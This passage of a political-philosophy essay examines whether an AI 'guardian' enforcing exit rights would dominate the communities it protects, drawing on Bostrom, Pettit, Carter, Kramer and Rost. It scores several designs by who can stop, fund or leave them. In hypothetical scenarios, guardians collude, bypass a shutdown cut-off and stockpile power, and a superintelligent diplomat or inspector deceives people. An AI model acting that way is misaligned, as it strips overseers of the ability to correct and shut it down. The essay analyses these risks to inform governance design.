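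A guardian whose mandate covered only the exit right and the harm floor would control fewer features of the world, but it would still need to be stronger than any community and to stay that way. It would count as a singleton unless something stronger existed, such as an alliance of states that could defeat it.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve problems that independent states can't, such as arms races, and in 2005 he thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form. The danger is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization does too. When a single state goes bad, its people may emigrate, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, and its citizens can see that other countries are better run. A singleton has no neighbours to provide these checks. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within it. A pluralist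 framework does that, which would help people escape a bad community but not a bad guardian, because every community they could move to would have the same guardian.

### Domination without interference

Whether people should object to a singleton depends largely on who controls it. In the republican theory of freedom defended by the philosopher Philip Pettit, you are free only if nobody dominates you. Somebody dominates you if they have an uncontrolled power to interfere in your choices, even if they never use it.

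*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) illustrates this with slavery in the American South and marriage in the nineteenth century. Some masters and husbands were kind. But a slave with a kind master could do as he liked only while the master remained well disposed, so he did everything by permission. He was better off than the slave of a cruel master, but his master still dominated him. Pettit also compares freedom to a set of open doors. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies his theory to AI, quotes his further requirement that there be "no doorkeeper who can close a door", or jam or conceal it, more or less with impunity.

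Ruth's elders are doorkeepers in this sense. They dominated her from the day they put her papers in the safe, and would have done so even if they had always intended to return them. This is a strong argument for enforcing the exit right, because it doesn't depend on showing that the elders are cruel. But the same argument applies to the guardian. It takes Ruth to the capital, and it could also keep her there or send her back. If only the guardian's good character prevents this, the guardian dominates her too, and with much more power than the elders had.

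Republicans object to power that depends only on the goodwill of whoever holds it. On this view, a guardian can stop an army or open a storeroom without dominating anybody, provided that the people subject to it control how it does so.

### Carter and Kramer on probability

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think you can explain what is wrong with domination without redefining freedom. They defend negative freedom, the view that you are unfree to do something if other people prevent you from doing it. Republican theorists often object that this overlooks people who live in fear of a master who never strikes.

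Kramer (2010) answers in *Freedom and the Rule of Law* that domination reduces people's overall freedom because it removes many combinations of actions. Suppose Ruth can insult an elder today and can walk to the next town tomorrow. If the elders would lock her up for the insult, she cannot do both. Their power has removed that combination from her options before anyone has touched her.

How much freedom she loses also depends on how likely the elders are to interfere. Carter's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Positive and Negative Liberty*, sets out this part of the argument. People under arbitrary power are usually more likely than others to suffer interference, and Carter's side holds that only this higher probability can explain their fear and insecurity.

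Kramer then imagines a man strong enough to exploit all his neighbours but "resolutely disinclined" to do so. The man is a diffident recluse who never makes anyone adjust to his wishes and almost certainly never will. Kramer concludes that he barely reduces anybody's freedom. Republican theorists have to say that he severely curtails it, which Kramer thinks distorts the situation.

A well-trained guardian might be like Kramer's recluse. Suppose the elders have a 30 percent chance of stopping Ruth if she tries to leave. The guardian reduces this to 1 percent, but has a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly confining her itself. Ruth is much freer if freedom depends on the probability of being stopped, but if it depends on not being subject to uncontrolled power, the guardian has replaced one source of domination with another.

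But Kramer can stipulate that his recluse is harmless, whereas the communities would need evidence about the guardian. A thousand test cases without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of about three in a thousand. Small yearly risks also add up. If the guardian had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of turning on the communities, the chance over a century would be nearly 10 percent. If it did turn on them, everybody would lose their freedom at once. Unlike the recluse, the guardian also patrols borders and enters buildings, so people have to adjust to it even when it behaves well.

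Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, explains that he and Kramer dispute what republicans mean by freedom, not whether republican policies are acceptable. Republicans and these critics could therefore both want keys, auditors and an independent adjudicator. If the communities obtained excellent evidence that the guardian was safe, someone who cared only about the probability of interference might decide that the keys were no longer worth the burden, while a republican would keep them.

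### How republicans answer

Republicans reply that what matters is whether others *can* interfere, however unlikely they are to do so. Taken literally, this is too demanding, because someone could always stab you in the street, and if that possibility makes you unfree to walk there, nobody is free to walk anywhere. Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner therefore say that others must be unable to interfere with impunity. The encyclopedia entry questions this too, because it is unclear how often attackers would have to be prosecuted to meet this condition, and some people will attack even if prosecution is certain.

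Lovett and Pettit give a better answer by separating two probabilities:

chance of interference = chance that the guardian wants to interfere × chance that it succeeds if it wants to

Suppose one guardian is so well trained that the chance it wants to abuse its power is one in a thousand, but nothing could stop it if it tried. A second, less well-trained guardian has a one-in-ten chance of wanting to, but a cut-off would stop it 99 times out of 100. The chance of abuse is one in a thousand in both cases, so Carter and Kramer have no reason to prefer either guardian based on that chance. Lovett and Pettit would say that the first guardian dominates people and the second largely does not, because they want protection to be as reliable as possible whatever the powerful party wants.

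Communities can test the cut-off by switching the guardian off, but they have to infer its goals from its past behavior. A drafter who agrees with Carter and Kramer about the meaning of freedom may still prefer the cut-off because it can be tested.

The encyclopedia entry describes another republican proposal, by Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett in 2019. They think a possible interference threatens freedom only if people cannot ignore it. Suppose the news gets out that a particular husband is benevolent. In a patriarchal society this matters, because employers may now offer his wife a job. In a society where people already expect husbands not to interfere, the news changes nothing, so everyone can ignore the fact that he might have been a tyrant.

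The same test could be useful for a guardian. If everyone were shown convincing proof that it would never exceed its mandate, the elders might revive the initiation rite they had dropped for fear of offending it. That would show they had not been free to ignore its power.

Critics object that this brings back the standard of low probability, since people ignore a danger when it is unlikely enough. They also describe a wife who is too ill and depressed to want to leave her house. Everybody knows she doesn't want to leave, so learning that her husband would not stop her changes nobody's behaviour, but he could still lock her in. Daniel is in a similar position because he has never thought of leaving the valley. Carter concludes in his entry that the dispute is unresolved, although he is a party to it.

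### Whether training can count as control

Suppose engineers have trained the guardian to reliably refuse to exceed its mandate. Lovett and Pettit say that benevolence and self-restraint do not remove domination, because control has to come from outside the powerful party. The guardian's defenders could answer that its restraint did come from outside, since engineers deliberately gave it that disposition and inspectors tested it, whereas a master's kindness is his own and he may lose it tomorrow. Republicans also disagree about what counts as control, and some accept suitably designed legal or constitutional constraints. A trained disposition might seem to be one of these.

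The guardian's disposition fails the republicans' own test, which is whether the protection would hold if the powerful party wanted something different. The disposition is part of what the guardian wants, so a flaw or bad update that changed it would also remove the protection, whereas a circuit that cut the guardian's power would still work.

Even if a trained disposition did count as control, it would be the company's control, because the company chose the examples and graded the results. If the company can still retrain the guardian, it could use the guardian to dominate everybody. If nobody can retrain the guardian, nobody controls it now, and people are living under decisions the company made years ago.

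Keys move control to the communities, but the communities could then become another master. Thomas Simpson argued against Pettit that a people able to control its government must also be able to dominate each of its own members. Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might gang up on you have no power over you until they know that the others are willing and share a way to act on it. They contrast strangers who live near a jogger's route with white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. If a white customer told a Black customer to leave, everybody there knew that the other white customers would back him.

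Key-holders are more like the café customers, because they know one another and have a procedure for acting together. If most communities despise Ruth's sect, its elders have reason to fear that the key-holders will suspend its protection. Pettit, as Rost notes, requires "equally shared control" over those in power, and a small group that always loses the vote has very little control. The mandate would have to stop the key-holders from suspending protection for one community alone.

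The argument also applies to divided guardians. Lovett and Pettit discuss a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together. Two benevolent masters dominate him if they already have the mutual awareness and plan they would need to do this, even if they never use the plan, but not merely because they might one day cooperate. Two guardians with an open communication channel could easily meet these conditions. Drafters can restrict and log the guardians' messages, but copies of the same AI might predict each other's choices without sending any.

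### Rost's six tests

Pettit's theory assumes that people can recognise an abuse and do something about it, but Rost questions this. He evaluates an imagined superintelligent authority whose powers cover only a defined domain. Lower levels of government keep all other powers, human institutions can suspend or replace the authority, and it needs regular reauthorisation. He also assumes that the authority tries to carry out its mandate, so any failures he finds would remain even if its engineers succeeded in giving it that aim.

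Rost takes six requirements from political theory and research on AI safety, and treats failure on any one of them as enough to make a proposal inadequate. Before applying each requirement to the superintelligent authority, he tries it on an existing institution:

| Requirement | What it asks | Existing institution | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can it justify its authority to the people under it? | Software used in criminal sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
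| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators and later emergency powers | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is contested |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
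| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels cannot cope? | The EU's yellow card | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Does the wider system survive if it fails? | Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability between the authority and the people it governs, whatever the authority's design.

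The legitimacy failure depends on a distinction between reasoning that is kept secret and reasoning that people could never follow. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they received warnings about its limitations. Its developer kept the workings secret, but COMPAS is a simple statistical model that people could have understood. A superintelligence might reason in ways that no human could follow even with full access. Rost thinks Raz's idea of authority as a service is the most promising way around this problem, although it also requires that people can check the authority's record. If better tools for inspecting AI made its reasoning understandable, he would move the legitimacy failure to the group of failures that technical progress might fix.

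Non-domination fails because the usual republican remedy is to reform the institution, which would not close a gap in ability. Member states, the European Parliament and the courts can all check the European Commission, though some scholars think it still faces too little political opposition. But when domination comes from a gap in ability, Rost argues, there is no official to replace or committee to restructure. He thinks political theorists have not yet worked out what contesting a decision would mean in that case.

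The other two structural failures are more familiar. Subsidiarity fails through his three routes of expansion. Resilience fails because a single authority is a single point of failure. Several systems that check one another might fix this, but the financial crisis shows how difficult that can be. Governments added new layers of regulation afterwards, yet the Financial Stability Board, which they set up to coordinate regulators, had no power to enforce its recommendations.

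### Whether the checks fail together

Rost also argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination stop working as separate checks on a superintelligence. One check on a central bank can be weak without weakening the others. The bank may say little about its reasoning and still have to answer a legislature's questions, and politicians can replace its governor. But overseers who cannot independently evaluate a superintelligence can't judge its reasons, assess its answers or recognise when to contest its decisions. All three checks depend on independent evaluation, so they fail together. Rost does not extend this claim to corrigibility, subsidiarity and resilience, which he thinks fail in other ways.

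The argument is plausible, but his comparisons support only part of it. He mostly tests each institution against a single requirement, so the comparisons can't show how often an institution that fails one requirement passes another. Central banks, his best case, show that the parts of accountability can work separately.

An obvious objection is that Rost built the result into his framework. He took his requirements from democratic and republican theories that expect citizens to understand and contest power, then applied them to a system he defined as far beyond human understanding. He replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely satisfy accountability, while sentencing software partly fails on legitimacy. He also admits the framework's commitments and asks, for each failure, whether the fault lies in the proposal or in the theory.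 He thinks the failures show that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

His first reply is weak because humans run all the existing institutions he tests, so the results could vary even if no superintelligence could ever pass. His second reply is better, but it limits the evaluation to showing that a superintelligent authority would not meet the standards people now apply to governments. It leaves open whether other standards could justify one. Rost says that a more permissive framework would need to base legitimacy on something like results, and to prevent domination through constraints that work however capable the authority is.

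His paper is also a preprint by a single author, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI. He presents it as political theory rather than a prediction and acknowledges that the list of requirements may be incomplete. The classification is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a final judgement.

A limited guardian could avoid some of these failures. Rost suggests confining a superintelligence to areas where people can judge the results. Anyone can check whether Ruth asked to leave and whether she reached the capital, but a warning about a new germ may be much harder to verify. Rost also worries about a gap in intelligence, whereas getting through a gate mostly takes strength. If the guardian had powerful robots but reasoned no better than a competent police officer, people could follow its reasons and recognise its abuses, but they would still need the keys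 to stop them.

### Five questions for any proposal

Bostrom's definition identifies whether a supreme power exists, Pettit's theory asks who controls it, and Rost asks whether they are able to. A drafter can turn these concerns into questions that apply to any design:

1. Who decides the limits? This includes who has the last word when the enforcer and a community read a limit differently, because a body that decides its own competence has no real limits.
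2. Who can stop it, without its cooperation?
3. Who can compete with it, by offering the same service or by growing strong enough to resist it?
4. Who funds it, and can they stop paying?
5. Who can leave its reach?

The table gives each of three designs 2 points if people outside the enforcer clearly have a given power, 1 if they have it only partly or only while a safeguard works, and 0 if they don't have it. Higher scores mean the enforcer is less like a sovereign. The single guardian has the adjudicator, keys and human-made batteries described earlier. The divided design has three territorial guardians with the same safeguards, roughly equal strength and different makers. The verification body can inspect sites and publish what it finds, but it has no weapons and cannot force entry. The scores are rough judgements.

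| Question | One guardian | Three guardians | Verification body without force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the limits? | 1. The adjudicator, while the keys can back its rulings | 1. The adjudicator, though the guardians may read its rulings differently | 2. The members, by treaty |
| Who can stop it? | 1. The key-holders, while the cut-off works | 2. The key-holders, or two guardians against the third | 2. Any member that bars the gate |
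| Who can compete with it? | 0. Nobody may build a rival | 1. The other guardians, but no newcomer | 2. Anyone who can inspect and publish |
| Who funds it? | 1. The communities, unless it earns or stockpiles its own resources | 1. The communities in each territory, with the same exception | 2. The members |
| Who can leave its reach? | 0. Nobody | 1. People who can cross a border | 2. Any member that withdraws |
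| Total out of 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The verification body gets a perfect score because it cannot force anybody to do anything, so it isn't a sovereign. But the limits that earn it this score may also cause it to fail. The elders can refuse it entry, and a country that wants a forbidden weapon can withdraw. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

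A body without force could still gain power in other ways. Neyman considers a guardian that prevents wars through diplomacy because countries refuse to give it enough weapons. If it were far more intelligent than the diplomats it dealt with, it might mislead them to get its way, and Lovett and Pettit count deceiving people about their options as interference. An AI inspector that nobody could check would have a similar power, since a false report could start a war. Its members would need their own instruments and rival inspectors, or it would no longer deserve full marks on competition.

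The members might also agree to punish any community that the body reported. Bostrom notes that a moral code could form a singleton if enough people adopted it and enforced it against everyone else. A verification body whose members always acted together on its reports might therefore be part of a singleton, even if it had no forces of its own. The members would together be the sovereign, and an unpopular community would have reason to fear them.

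The scores of the armed designs depend heavily on their safeguards. If the three guardians colluded, people could no longer escape one by moving to another's territory, and none of the three would help to stop the others. Their total would fall from six to three, the same as the single guardian's. If a single guardian bypassed the cut-off and stockpiled batteries, the adjudicator could not enforce its rulings, the key-holders could not stop the guardian, and the communities could not weaken it by withholding supplies. Its total would fall to zero, even though its mandate had not changed.
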